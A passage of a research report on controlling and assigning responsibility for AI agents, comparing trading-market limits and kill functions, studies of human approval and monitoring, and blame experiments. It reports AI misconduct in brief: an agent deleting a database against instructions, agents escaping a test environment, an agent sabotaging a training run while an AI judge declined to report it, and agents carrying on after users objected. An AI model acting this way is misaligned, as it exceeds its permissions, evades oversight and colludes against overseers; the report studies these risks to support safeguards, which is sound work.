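The emergency stop, known as a kill function, works only if the firm knows which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order. Compliance staff must always be able to use the kill function or reach someone who can. But the kill function cancels only orders that have not yet become trades, and Knight's millions of trades were already complete. RTS 6 therefore also requires an automatic stop, close to the control Knight needed, which shuts the system off after a set number of repeated executions until a designated employee turns it back on.

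RTS 6 still requires human approval, but mostly of the algorithm rather than of each order. The firm must record who made each material change to the software and who approved it. If the firm buys the software from another company, it remains fully responsible for meeting the rules.

EU regulators also distinguish between software that advises and software that acts. Software that only tells a trader about an opportunity is not algorithmic trading if a person then places the order without an algorithm. But if the software picks the price, timing or quantity, the *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), a non-binding document from the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, counts it as algorithmic trading even when a trader must approve every order. Human review carries much more weight in US medical law, which can exempt software from regulation as a device if a doctor can review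 the basis for its recommendations.

ESMA wrote the briefing partly because of a 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets, which a Citigroup trader's mistaken order set off. It wants firms to have "hard blocks", limits that a trader cannot override alone or get around by splitting an order into smaller ones. It also recommends "soft blocks", warnings at lower thresholds that a trader can dismiss. When software splits an order, the limits should apply to both the pieces and the original order, since each piece can look harmless by itself.

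### Limits for agents

Most of these controls have an equivalent for an agent that looks after servers.

| Trading control | Equivalent for the shop's agent |
|---|---|
| Only authorised people can use the connection | The agent's credentials give access to server settings but not to customer records |
| Price and size limits | The agent can set the connection limit only between 50 and 250 |
| Credit limit | It can spend at most $200 a day on extra servers |
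| Automatic stop after repeated executions | After three changes in an hour it loses access until an engineer restores it |
| Kill function | An engineer can cut off its access from an account that it cannot reach |

"Direct and exclusive control" matters here too. The software that carries out the change has to reject any number above 250. Instructing the agent not to exceed it is not a limit in this sense, because an agent can ignore its instructions, as the one that deleted PocketOS's database did.

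People can undo many changes to servers more easily than they can undo stock trades. If the shop's monitoring software restored the old connection limit whenever payments failed for a minute, the small traders would lose a few sales instead of a day's sales. Deleted data is harder to recover. FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), from the industry body that oversees American brokers, describes it as effective practice to keep encrypted backups off the network and regularly test whether they can be restored. It also recommends giving every account, human or not, only the access it needs. This matters for backups because they offer little protection if the agent's own credentials allow it to delete them.

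Some actions vary too much for a fixed rule, so a person or system has to judge them. DeBardeleben proposes that the process that suggests an action should not be its only approver and auditor. In his design, one component drafts a change and another reviews both the change and the evidence for it. A gate holds sensitive changes for further approval. The component that carries out the change works only in a restricted area. An auditor later reads the whole series of changes for patterns such as an agent's access that keeps growing, because each change may look reasonable alone.

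Banks and accountants have long separated these jobs to prevent fraud, and Knight's lack of a second technician shows that separating them also helps prevent honest mistakes. DeBardeleben concedes that most of his proposal is ordinary reliability engineering, but that seems to be an advantage, since companies already know how to do it.

### What financial regulators say about trading agents

Regulators have so far mostly applied their existing rules to agents built on language models. FINRA warned in December 2025 that agents may go beyond the authority a user meant to give them, and that their many steps of reasoning can be hard to trace. It suggested that brokers consider how to restrict and record agents' actions and where to involve a person, but it set no new requirements. Ruppert's later post, *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, listed "trade execution agents" among the kinds that brokers were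 beginning to explore.

Ordinary investors were soon using them too. Finance Magnates' *FCA's Landmark AI Review Lands After the Agents Already Arrived* counts at least ten brokers and platform vendors that connected AI agents to customers' live accounts in the first half of 2026. Robinhood, an American broker, lets customers link another company's agent to a designated "agentic" account, according to LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026). Adoni's *Getting to Know your (AI) Agent* (2026) reports that Robinhood considers customers "solely responsible" for how they build the agents and what the agents do.

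This mostly doesn't conflict with the market access rule, because the two mostly concern different losses. The broker must block an order that exceeds a customer's credit limit, whether a person or an agent sent it. But the rule's financial limits protect the broker and the market, not the customer's savings. An agent could lose an entire $5,000 account through small, fully funded, badly chosen trades that might all pass the checks. The customer's main protection is then the size of the account, as long as the agent cannot borrow or move in more money.

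In June 2026 eight Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee wrote to the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, about agents that trade for retail customers. In their letter, *Request for Information re Agentic Trading* (Foster and Sherman, 2026), they raised the issue of AI developers' accountability, since the market access rule does not cover developers unless they are also brokers. They also asked whether existing securities laws are enough, according to Orrick's *Democratic lawmakers press SEC on broker-dealer and AI developer responsibilities* (2026).

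In July 2026, a review for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) decided against proposing AI-specific rules. Finance Magnates reports that it relied instead on two existing schemes: the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to aim for good outcomes for customers, and the Senior Managers Regime, which makes named executives accountable for parts of a firm's business. The FCA and three other British regulators published a joint paper on agents. According to Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI*, that paper means no UK regulator will accept "my agent did it" as a defence.

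ESMA has looked more closely at how AI might strain the older rules. RTS 6 does not mention AI, and it requires new tests only after a substantial change. A model that a firm keeps adjusting could therefore change substantially over time without being retested, because each adjustment seems too small to require it. ESMA tells firms to manage that risk and to be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions, which may be difficult for a firm that rents a language model from another company.

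### Harms that nobody foresaw

Limits set in advance stop only the kinds of harm that somebody anticipated. Knight had a price check that capped orders at 9.5% above or below the market price. The check could not stop large numbers of duplicate orders at ordinary prices, and it did not apply to the 212 orders that set off the disaster. Ten months earlier, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk accidentally used test data for real quotes. The firm fixed that problem without asking what else might send bad orders.

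Supporters can answer that a limit on the total works whatever the cause. If the $2 million limit had been automatic, it would have stopped a software fault, a hacker or a clumsy trader equally well. A price limit also works without anyone knowing why a price is wrong. It would have stopped the trades in *Quoine v B2C2*, a Singapore case in which software exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. In the shop, the rule against going above 250 connections works only if someone has looked up the database's capacity, but restoring the old setting when payments fail doesn't require knowing that capacity.

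The case for limits set in advance is weaker for harm that nobody can count or undo. If an agent emails the customer list to the wrong address, it has taken a single action that costs almost nothing, so it won't exceed any limit on daily totals. An approval prompt may still be worth the delay here, if the person who answers it reads the address.

### Commands are harder to limit than orders

A stock order consists of a few facts, mainly the share, the quantity, the price and whether to buy or sell. A server command can do almost anything, and its effect depends on where it runs. A command that deletes temporary files may differ by only a few characters from one that deletes customer records.

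An agent can also reach a forbidden result by permitted steps. Suppose the shop's agent cannot raise the connection limit above 250, so it starts a second copy of the shop's software, which may also open 250 connections. Together the two copies can open 500, but the database still fails at 300. A trader who splits up a blocked order creates the same problem. The remedy in both cases is a limit on the total, but somebody has to realise which total matters. Containment can also fail, as it did in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment through a vulnerability that nobody had known about.

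One practical reply is to give the agent fewer tools. Instead of a command line, it could have five functions, including one that changes the connection limit within a fixed range. A call to that function is about as easy to check as a stock order. The company would lose some of what it paid for, since an agent with only five functions cannot repair a fault that nobody predicted. As a compromise, the company could give the agent a command line on the staging system and only the five functions on production.

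Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, suggests five criteria for how much freedom an AI should have to take an action: how serious the consequences are, whether anyone can reverse them, how urgent the action is, how easily someone can verify the result, and whether an attacker might interfere. Restarting a slow web server does well on most of these. Deleting old backups has serious consequences that are hard to reverse, and it is rarely urgent, so it can usually wait for a person's approval.

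### Checkers with the same blind spots

If commands are too varied for fixed rules, a company may have a second language model review what the first one proposes. The trouble is that two models trained on similar data may overlook the same things. Ghanem shows why this matters with a formula that builds on older research into software reliability:

P(escape) = E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t)

Here b is the chance that the first model makes a mistake on a given task, and t is the chance that the checker misses a mistake on that task. E is the average over all tasks, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when the two tend to fail on the same tasks.

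If the agent does 1,000 tasks, of which 200 are hard, and gets only half of the hard ones wrong, it makes 100 mistakes, a rate of 10%. The checker would miss half of any mistakes on the hard tasks and none on the easy ones, which also averages 10% over all the tasks. Multiplying the two rates would give 1% of the tasks, or 10, ending in an unnoticed mistake. The actual number is 50, because all 100 mistakes are on hard tasks, where the checker misses half.

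Ghanem calls the ratio between the actual and expected figures the coincident-failure ratio, which is 5 in this example. A company could estimate it by comparing how often the checker misses the agent's own mistakes with how often it misses mistakes that someone else has planted. People have the same problem. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 programs that people had written separately failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Ghanem expects models that write, defend and test the same software to do worse than people, but he labels this a hypothesis because nobody has yet measured it across all three jobs.

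The checker may also share the agent's preferences. DeBardeleben describes a simulation by Anthropic in which an agent sabotaged a training run it objected to. An AI judge read the record of the agent's actions and declined to report the sabotage because it had the same objection.

Using a model from another company to review the agent's actions helps somewhat, although the two models may have learned from much of the same public text. A check that uses no language model is better for the faults it covers. A short program that compares the proposed connection limit with the database's real maximum will always reject a limit of 400 if the maximum is lower, however convincing the agent's reasons are. A human reviewer can also be independent, but less so after reading the model's verdict. Whether human or automated review catches more is an empirical question, and Anthropic has compared the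 two.

With good automatic checks, Ghanem would still have people decide what the system is supposed to do, answer for the result, and halt everything if the checks may have failed. At Knight, people were responsible for halting the system on the morning of 1 August, but nobody had told them when to disconnect the router.

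## Can a human approver or supervisor stop a wrong action?

If the shop's agent had asked permission before it changed the connection limit, the engineer on duty at two in the morning would have seen an approval prompt for a command that sets the limit to 400. To prevent the outage, she would have had to find the number suspicious, look up what the database could handle, and reject the command.

Whether approvers can stop wrong actions matters most to the view that a person must make each consequential decision. If they seldom can, an approval rule records who approved the action but gives very little protection. The question also affects the view that liability should pass to the developer, because "the user approved it" is a poor defence if users could not realistically have caught the mistake. It matters less to those who would hold the deploying organisation responsible, since they can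 say that the organisation should have chosen a better safeguard. Supporters of limits set in advance assume that approval mostly fails, and their case would be weaker if it worked.

People can supervise AI agents in at least three ways. They can approve a single action just before it happens, review a plan before the agent starts, or watch the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Someone who is bad at one of these may be good at another, so findings from a study of one may not apply to the others.

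### One dangerous command among the routine ones

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users to approve most commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid professional testers worked with the agent in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, one ordinary approval prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

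Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected the command. Anthropic also put the same commands to its automated check, a language model that reviews the agent's actions in place of the user, and the check blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The two often disagreed:

| | Person rejected | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

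The person and the check together stopped 943 commands, six more than the check alone, which raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, which is only a guess, people would have to read about 175,000 prompts for each additional dangerous command they stopped. At five seconds a prompt, that is more than 240 hours of reading.

The testers also rejected only about 5% of the commands that the check missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked. Ghanem's warning about checkers with the same blind spots therefore seems to apply, to a small extent, to a person and a model as well as to two models.

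Testers rejected the dangerous command about 17% of the time when it appeared early in a session, and about 5% of the time when it appeared after 50 or more other prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these rates compare different people. Fatigue or habit may explain the difference, but the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start.

The result has other limits. The testers had no stake in the code. An engineer whose own shop could go down might read more carefully, though people who know they are being evaluated may also take more care than usual. The experiment tested one kind of prompt, with an obviously dangerous command. Anthropic also published it while announcing that the automated check would become the default, so it had a commercial reason to welcome the result. Even so, people would have to do more than six times as well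 to match the check, and a stake in the code seems very unlikely to make that much difference.

The shop's error would probably be harder for both of them to catch, because a limit of 400 doesn't look dangerous. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the check reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the information the agent has looked up, partly so that hostile text in a file cannot influence it. The check would therefore not have had the database's limit of 300 connections, even if the agent had just read it. The check might still have blocked the change because it affected production.

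In the same article, Anthropic reports a less favourable test, in which the check missed 17% of 52 real cases where the agent had gone further than an employee wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. Some of the 52 cases were included because an employee had refused the action, so people do sometimes stop a real one. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production themselves. That seems right if they investigate the change, but the experiment gives little reason to think that a prompt alone will make them do so.

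Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions in which users approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. These sessions involved real code, but the comparison is weaker because users chose their own mode and may have been doing different kinds of work in each.

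### People object to plans more often

Users of Claude Code reject only 3% of prompts for single actions but 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting work. The higher rate shows that people engage with plans, but not that they find the dangerous ones, since a user may reject a plan only because they prefer another approach. Nor does the 3% rate show that people review commands badly, because it could be more than enough if nearly all commands are harmless.

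*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested plan review more directly. In the study, 248 people used a simulated assistant for six everyday tasks, such as paying off a credit card or booking a flight. The assistant's initial plans were correct for three tasks and flawed for the other three. Some participants could edit the plan, some could approve or change each step as the assistant carried it out, some could do both, and the rest could do neither.

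Taking part helped people fix flawed plans and mistakes in carrying them out, though in some tasks they made the plan worse. Taking part did not make them better at judging whether the result was right, which He and colleagues attribute partly to wrong plans that sounded plausible. The assistant ran on GPT-3.5, which is now a very old model. A newer one would make fewer mistakes, but its wrong plans might also be more convincing.

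A plan can also leave out the detail that matters. An engineer could reasonably approve "Raise the connection limit to stop the errors" for the shop, but the mistake is in the number, which the agent might not choose until later. Plan review is probably better at catching an agent that misunderstands the task than one that understands it but gets a value wrong.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, saw something similar with an agent that operates a web browser. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and in ten of twelve attempts the person and the agent together got it wrong. In a later study, people who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process. The researchers then built a display showing the task's requirements and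 the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but they were hardly more accurate, and they were more confident when they missed an error. Each study had only twelve participants, so these results are suggestive at best.

### Checking finished code

An engineer who reviews a pull request has more time than one who answers a prompt, and can test the change before accepting it. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of approval with 36 people who knew Python. A coding agent wrote a function for each task, and the participants decided when it was ready to hand over. In some tasks the researchers had planted a defect that the supplied tests did not detect. They had told participants that the tests covered only basic functionality.

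Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects, or 39%. In 65 cases they did some checking beyond the supplied tests, but it often had nothing to do with the fault. For example, one defect made a billing program ignore refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal it, but charging a customer and refunding the same amount would, because the balance should then be zero. In 35 cases the participant produced evidence that exposed the defect, but in five of those they looked at it and still missed the defect.

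When participants missed the defect, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five 79% of the time. A company therefore can't rely on its approvers to say when they are unsure. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners fixed 17%, although there were only seven people in one group and six in the other.

A visible failure made participants more careful, but perhaps only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a task with failed tests, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from just six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. If even part of the drop is real, people supervising an agent that usually works will quickly lose the caution that its last mistake produced.

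The 39% is not directly comparable with the 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment, because the errors were different and some of the defects here were very hard to find. Participants fixed 8% of the defects in one task and 75% in another. Still, people who caught a defect spent an average of nearly eleven minutes on the task, compared with about six for those who missed it, and people are unlikely to spend eleven minutes on an approval prompt.

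### Doctors given wrong advice

Most experiments in medicine test people who receive advice, a task closest to approving a single action. A doctor who accepts a suggested diagnosis does much the same thing as an engineer who accepts a suggested command, though the doctor usually has more training and time.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians in the trial had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. These physicians scored 73.3% for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After adjustment,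 the difference was 14 percentage points.

NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the participants looked at the recommendations, although they didn't have to. Only half of the altered group's recommendations contained errors, so the effect on those cases was probably larger than the average suggests. But the comparison group had correct advice, which may have raised its scores. The trial shows that physicians do worse with wrong advice than with correct advice, and that training doesn't remove the difference. It doesn't show how the same physicians would have done without AI advice.

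The best-known figures come from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
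|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group was right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. An error rate of 12 in 40 is much higher than a hospital would accept from a real product. If errors had been rarer, the readers might have trusted the suggestions even more.

*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* compared participants' interpretations of radiographic images before and after they saw the AI's feedback. Wrong feedback reduced their accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 points among students, while correct feedback raised it by 13.4 points overall. The loss from wrong feedback was much smaller than in the mammogram experiment. One plausible reason is that people who have already committed to an answer are harder to mislead, which supports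 the FDA's requirement that radiologists read a mammogram before they see the computer's marks.

Medical studies provide much less evidence about supervising a system that acts than about approving single actions. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of the research, found that few studies raised the problem of clinicians losing track of what an automated system is doing, and that none had evaluated it systematically over time. Doctors who review Doctronic's prescription renewals are approving single actions. If Utah lets the chatbot renew prescriptions alone and asks doctors only to monitor the results, very little of the medical evidence will apply.

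### Citigroup's 711 warnings

On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup's London subsidiary wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. The trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for value, which created an order worth $444 billion. The order caused the flash crash that later led EU regulators to recommend hard blocks. A human made the error and software gave the warnings, so the case isn't evidence about AI, but it is an unusually detailed record of how a professional responded to a series of chances to stop.

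According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), a price feed was unavailable that morning, so the one field the trader checked showed minus 58 million, which looked right. At 8:56 a pop-up listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader overrode the warnings without reading them all, then clicked "OK" in a final confirmation window. That window showed the total value of what was left, about $196 billion, which was more than 3,000 times the intended amount.

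The limits that nobody could override worked better. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, 65 of the 711 warnings were hard blocks, and these removed $248 billion from the order before the final confirmation appeared. Other automatic controls suspended most of the rest as the trading software began to sell it in small pieces. But London had no limit on the total value of an order. Citigroup's New York desk had introduced one in 2013, and at the $4 billion level set by the time of the incident, it would have cancelled the entire order.

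Citigroup also had staff to monitor orders. The team responsible was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not act on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. Its staff were phoning colleagues and reading the news to find out why the market was falling. A separate monitoring team, whose system filtered out nearly all the alerts, sent an email about the problem at 9:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order.

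The trader, who had approved the order twice without understanding it, was able to stop it. At 9:07 the trader opened a different screen, which showed the desk's overall exposure, and saw a large and growing negative number where there should have been a positive one. By the time the cancellation went through at 9:10, Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and it lost $48 million. The trader recognised the mistake on seeing a figure that clearly differed from the expected one. The 711 warnings had not revealed such a discrepancy, because most of them concerned individual shares and the one about the total showed only that the system could not calculate it.

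The trader's mistake supports the critics of approval prompts, but it also suggests how to design a better one. A prompt that showed the $444 billion sale next to the trader's largest order that year would have been much harder to dismiss. The shop's prompt could likewise show the proposed 400 next to the database's maximum of 300.

### Watching a system run

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) explained why it is difficult to monitor automated systems. She wrote mainly about chemical plants and similar processes, where operators had stopped controlling the equipment by hand and instead monitored the computers that did. Drawing on earlier experiments, she argued that even a highly motivated person cannot watch for rare events for more than about half an hour. Operators also lose the skills they need to take over because they no longer practise them, and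 an emergency requires more skill than normal operation.

Bainbridge saw a deeper problem in asking a person to check decisions that a computer was installed to make better and faster than a person could. She called this "an impossible task". At most, the person can judge whether the results look acceptable. An automatic alarm helps, but somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators write down readings doesn't keep them alert, since they can copy numbers without taking them in. Approval prompts that require only a click probably have the same weakness.

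In 2014 Linda Onnasch and colleagues tested part of this argument by combining 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. More automation tended to improve people's performance on routine work but worsen it when the automation broke down and they had to do the task themselves. The researchers ranked the degrees of automation within each experiment and calculated how closely the ranking matched performance, on a scale from −1 to +1, where +1 would mean that performance always improved as automation increased. The average was +0.51 for routine work and −0.34 when the automation broke down.

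The trade-off was sharpest in experiments that moved from software that analyses a situation to software that chooses a response. The averages in those experiments were +0.68 for routine work and −0.90 for recovery from a breakdown, but the second average comes from only two experiments.

If that pattern is real, people start to lose control of decisions before a system begins to act. An advisory system that recommends a limit of 400 has already chosen the response, even though an engineer types it in. Showing her the logs and the database's capacity would keep her more involved than giving her the limit.

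Most participants in the 18 experiments were students, and a total breakdown is easier to notice than an agent that keeps working but does something wrong. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such data can predict performance in a reasonably complex workplace, because complex systems differ in kind from the simple ones researchers can build. This is a fair objection to relying on the exact numbers, but it weakens the general finding less, since that fits what happened on Air France flight 447 and in the Uber crash in Tempe.

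Driving researchers distinguish between drivers taking over when the car prompts them, as at SAE level 3, and noticing a problem without a prompt, as at level 2.

Taking over when prompted is easier, but the time people need still varies widely. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 drivers in a simulator to resume control when nothing urgent was happening. The typical driver took about four and a half seconds, or six if they had been reading, but the range was about 2 to 26 seconds. The ten or so seconds that Mercedes allows would have been enough for most of these drivers but not the slowest. Drivers also need longer to work out what is going on around the car than to put a hand on the wheel.

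Results are less consistent when people must supervise without being prompted. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) cites some studies in which drivers looked away from the road much more often when the system was on, and others in which supervising the car took about as much mental effort as driving it. What people do with their free attention probably matters more than how much they have. Across a dozen older experiments, drivers whose cars controlled both steering and speed completed about 2.6 times as many tasks on an in-car screen as people who drove by hand.

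The evidence about people watching AI agents comes mostly from incidents and observation. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) found that people step in when a web-browsing agent gets stuck, repeats itself or ignores a requirement, such as shoes under $100. These problems are all fairly easy to see. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), an analysis of reported incidents, includes a less visible problem. An agent from Lovable, a service that builds applications, wrote an access check backwards, so it blocked authorized users and admitted unauthorized ones. More than 170 applications went live with the flaw, and one exposed 18,697 user records.

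Supervisors sometimes notice a wrong action but cannot stop it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* reports that in 25 of 42 failed interventions with less autonomous agents, the user had objected and the agent carried on or went further. With more autonomous agents, the chance to intervene had typically passed before anyone could use it. A collection of incidents leaves out every case in which a supervisor succeeded, so it cannot show how often supervision fails. These incidents do strengthen the case for a kill function, since telling the agent to stop may not be enough.

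### An experiment with planted errors

None of these studies tested the same kind of people on the same errors in all three roles. The evidence is strongest for approving single actions, where controlled experiments in coding and medicine point in the same direction and the Citigroup case is consistent with them. The evidence on plans consists of one sizeable experiment with an old model and a rejection rate that is hard to interpret. Researchers have long studied how people watch automation in aircraft, factories and cars, but there is hardly any controlled evidence on watching AI agents.

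A large software company could fill much of the gap with an experiment. It would randomly assign its engineers to four groups, which would approve each command, approve a plan at the start, watch a live log with a stop button, or rely on an automated check. All the engineers would work on systems they were responsible for. Over several weeks, researchers would plant the same errors in each group's work, perhaps one in every 500 actions, without letting the planted commands actually run. Some errors would be obvious, such as deleting a database, and others would resemble the change from 100 connections to 400. With about 130 planted errors in each group, the researchers could reliably distinguish a catch rate of 14% from one of 28%.

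The researchers would also have to count how often people stopped correct actions, because an engineer who rejects everything catches every error. They could give some approvers a prompt that shows the relevant limit beside the proposed value, to test whether the prompt's design is the main problem. Airports already test security staff in a similar way, by inserting images of fake weapons into the X-rays they examine. Before Utah lets the chatbot work alone, it could add invented patients to the renewals that doctors review and count how many wrong prescriptions the doctors catch.

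If engineers caught most of the planted errors in plans but few in single commands, it would be sensible to require human approval for plans and rely on automatic limits for commands. If they caught few in any role, even with their own systems at stake, human approval would be hard to defend as a safety measure. Its supporters would then have to argue that it ensures somebody can explain the decision afterwards, but a person who approved a decision without understanding it would have difficulty explaining it.

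## Whom do observers and jurors blame when the system's role changes?

If the shop's engineer approves a connection limit of 400, people can blame her for the outage. They might blame her less if the agent made the change while she slept. Such judgments can have legal consequences in the US, where juries of ordinary people decide many negligence cases. If jurors excuse the user when software acts by itself, the companies that make agents will probably pay more of the damages, whichever theory of responsibility lawyers prefer.

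Researchers mostly study this with vignettes, short invented stories that participants read before rating how much each party is to blame. To see how much a detail matters, they change only that detail and give each version to different people. The method's obvious weaknesses are that participants face no consequences for blaming someone and that a few paragraphs leave out most of what a jury would hear.

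### A bank theft with two suspects

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, wrote a story about a man called Henry Brown, a popular AI system, and the theft of millions of dollars from a bank. About 160 people from the UK and the US each read one of three versions. The AI breaks into the accounts in all of them, but the decision to do so comes about differently:

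- Brown tells the AI to make money quickly by breaking into accounts at the bank.
- Brown tells the AI only to make money quickly, and the AI decides to rob the bank.
- Brown merely mentions that he wants to fund a political campaign. The AI decides that money would increase its own influence, and robs the bank to get it.

In a later experiment, another 160 people read versions with the roles swapped, in which the AI gave the instructions and a person broke into the accounts. Participants rated each party's blame separately, from 0 to 100.

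| Who decided on the theft? | Who broke in? | Blame for the person | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person | The AI | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| The AI, after the person asked for money | The AI | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| The AI, which also set its own goal | The AI | 49.4 | 73.2 |
| The AI | The person | 87.1 | 57.3 |
| The person, after the AI told them to make money | The person | 93.9 | 25.9 |

The AI does the same thing in the first three rows, but participants blamed it 26 points more, and Brown 37 points less, when the AI chose the theft than when Brown did. They were therefore responding to who chose the means rather than who carried them out. Letting the AI choose its own goal as well made almost no further difference.

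In terms of the four stages of automation described by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, blame shifted with who selected the action, not who executed it. This differs from the distinction between advising and acting. If the shop's engineer types "set the limit to 400" and the agent obeys, the agent is acting, but observers would probably blame her. They would probably put more of the blame on the agent if she typed "stop the errors" and it chose 400, though she might see little difference between the two instructions.

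However, the experiment doesn't quite separate the choice of means from bad intentions. In the version where Brown orders the theft, Carro and Lagnado call him "a malicious user", and he plainly wants a crime, whereas an engineer who picks a wrong number intends no harm. The AI also finds the bank's security flaws by itself in that version, so blame apparently depended on who decided to steal rather than who solved the technical problems.

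The fourth row is closest to an advisory system, because the AI suggests the plan and a person carries it out. Compared with the second row, where the AI chooses and commits the theft, the person's blame is 37 points higher and the AI's is 16 points lower. This is roughly what one would expect if people are blamed less when they no longer take the last step. But the person in the fourth row knowingly robs a bank, while the man in the second row only asked for money. The gap could be much smaller for an honest mistake, such as a wrong server setting.

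Participants also treated people and software differently in the same role. An AI that broke in on a person's orders received 47 points of blame, but a person who broke in on an AI's orders received 87. Carro and Lagnado suggest that participants see a person as free to refuse and an AI tool as bound to obey. Their explanation is plausible, but they did not measure how much control participants thought the person or the AI had.

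### Adding a developer, or dividing the software

Two further experiments, each with about 160 people, changed who else was in the story. In one, Carro and Lagnado added the company that developed the AI. In the version where Brown ordered the theft, the developer had found in testing that its system could attack banks, but released it anyway to beat competitors. In the version where the AI chose the theft, the developer had skipped the tests that might have revealed the danger.

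Participants saw the developer as a major cause of the loss in both versions, and rated it about the same whether it had ignored the test results or never run the tests. They blamed a user who had ordered the theft more than they blamed the developer, though they thought the developer was better able to foresee the harm.

Adding the developer to the story hardly changed how much people blamed the AI, but it reduced how much they blamed the user, most clearly when the AI had chosen the theft. This is surprising because the new version also mentioned that the user had left the system unsupervised, which should have made him look worse. People seem to compare the humans in a story with one another and judge the machine separately. If so, a user has a good reason to bring the developer into a lawsuit.

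The other experiment divided the AI into a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out. When the software had chosen the theft, participants rated the user's blame at 28 if they read about the divided system and 50 if they read about a single AI system, although he had done the same thing in both cases. The ratings did not have to add up to a fixed total, so participants did not have to blame him less. A lawyer defending the user of an agent might therefore benefit from describing the agent as a planner, a memory and a set of tools.

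The tool also received more blame than the language model (79 versus 70), so carrying out the theft did add to the blame when both were software.

Comparisons between experiments are less reliable than those within them, because Carro and Lagnado recruited each group separately. Participants who read about the developer or the divided system were about eight years older on average than those who read the original versions. All the experiments also use the same bank theft, and participants in other countries might judge it differently.

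### Supervised machines and autonomous ones

Supervisors are the people most at risk of becoming a moral crumple zone, and a man who asks a chatbot for money is not a supervisor. In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, Lima, Cha and colleagues (2021) varied supervision directly. They gave 3,315 US residents a story in which an AI program, a robot or a human caused harm in medicine or war. They described the culprit as either "supervised by a human" or "completely autonomous".

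Participants thought the supervisor was more responsible, and deserved more punishment, when the machine was supervised than when it was autonomous. They held other potentially liable parties, such as the manufacturer, more responsible when the machine was autonomous. This is the clearest experimental support for the idea that responsibility moves from the supervisor towards the manufacturer as a system gains autonomy. It also suggests that a manufacturer could reduce its share of responsibility by making sure someone has the title of supervisor, even if that person can do very little.

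However, this study compares machines that act with two different degrees of autonomy, and includes none that only advise. Autonomy also had only a small effect on ratings of the machine's own responsibility, accounting for about 1% of the variation.

*Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) looks more like the missing comparison. It used real cases from Broward County, Florida, where courts consult a program called COMPAS that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. About 200 people read that an AI program or a human adviser had advised a judge on bail, and that the judge always followed the advice. About 200 others read that an AI program or a human judge had made the bail decision.

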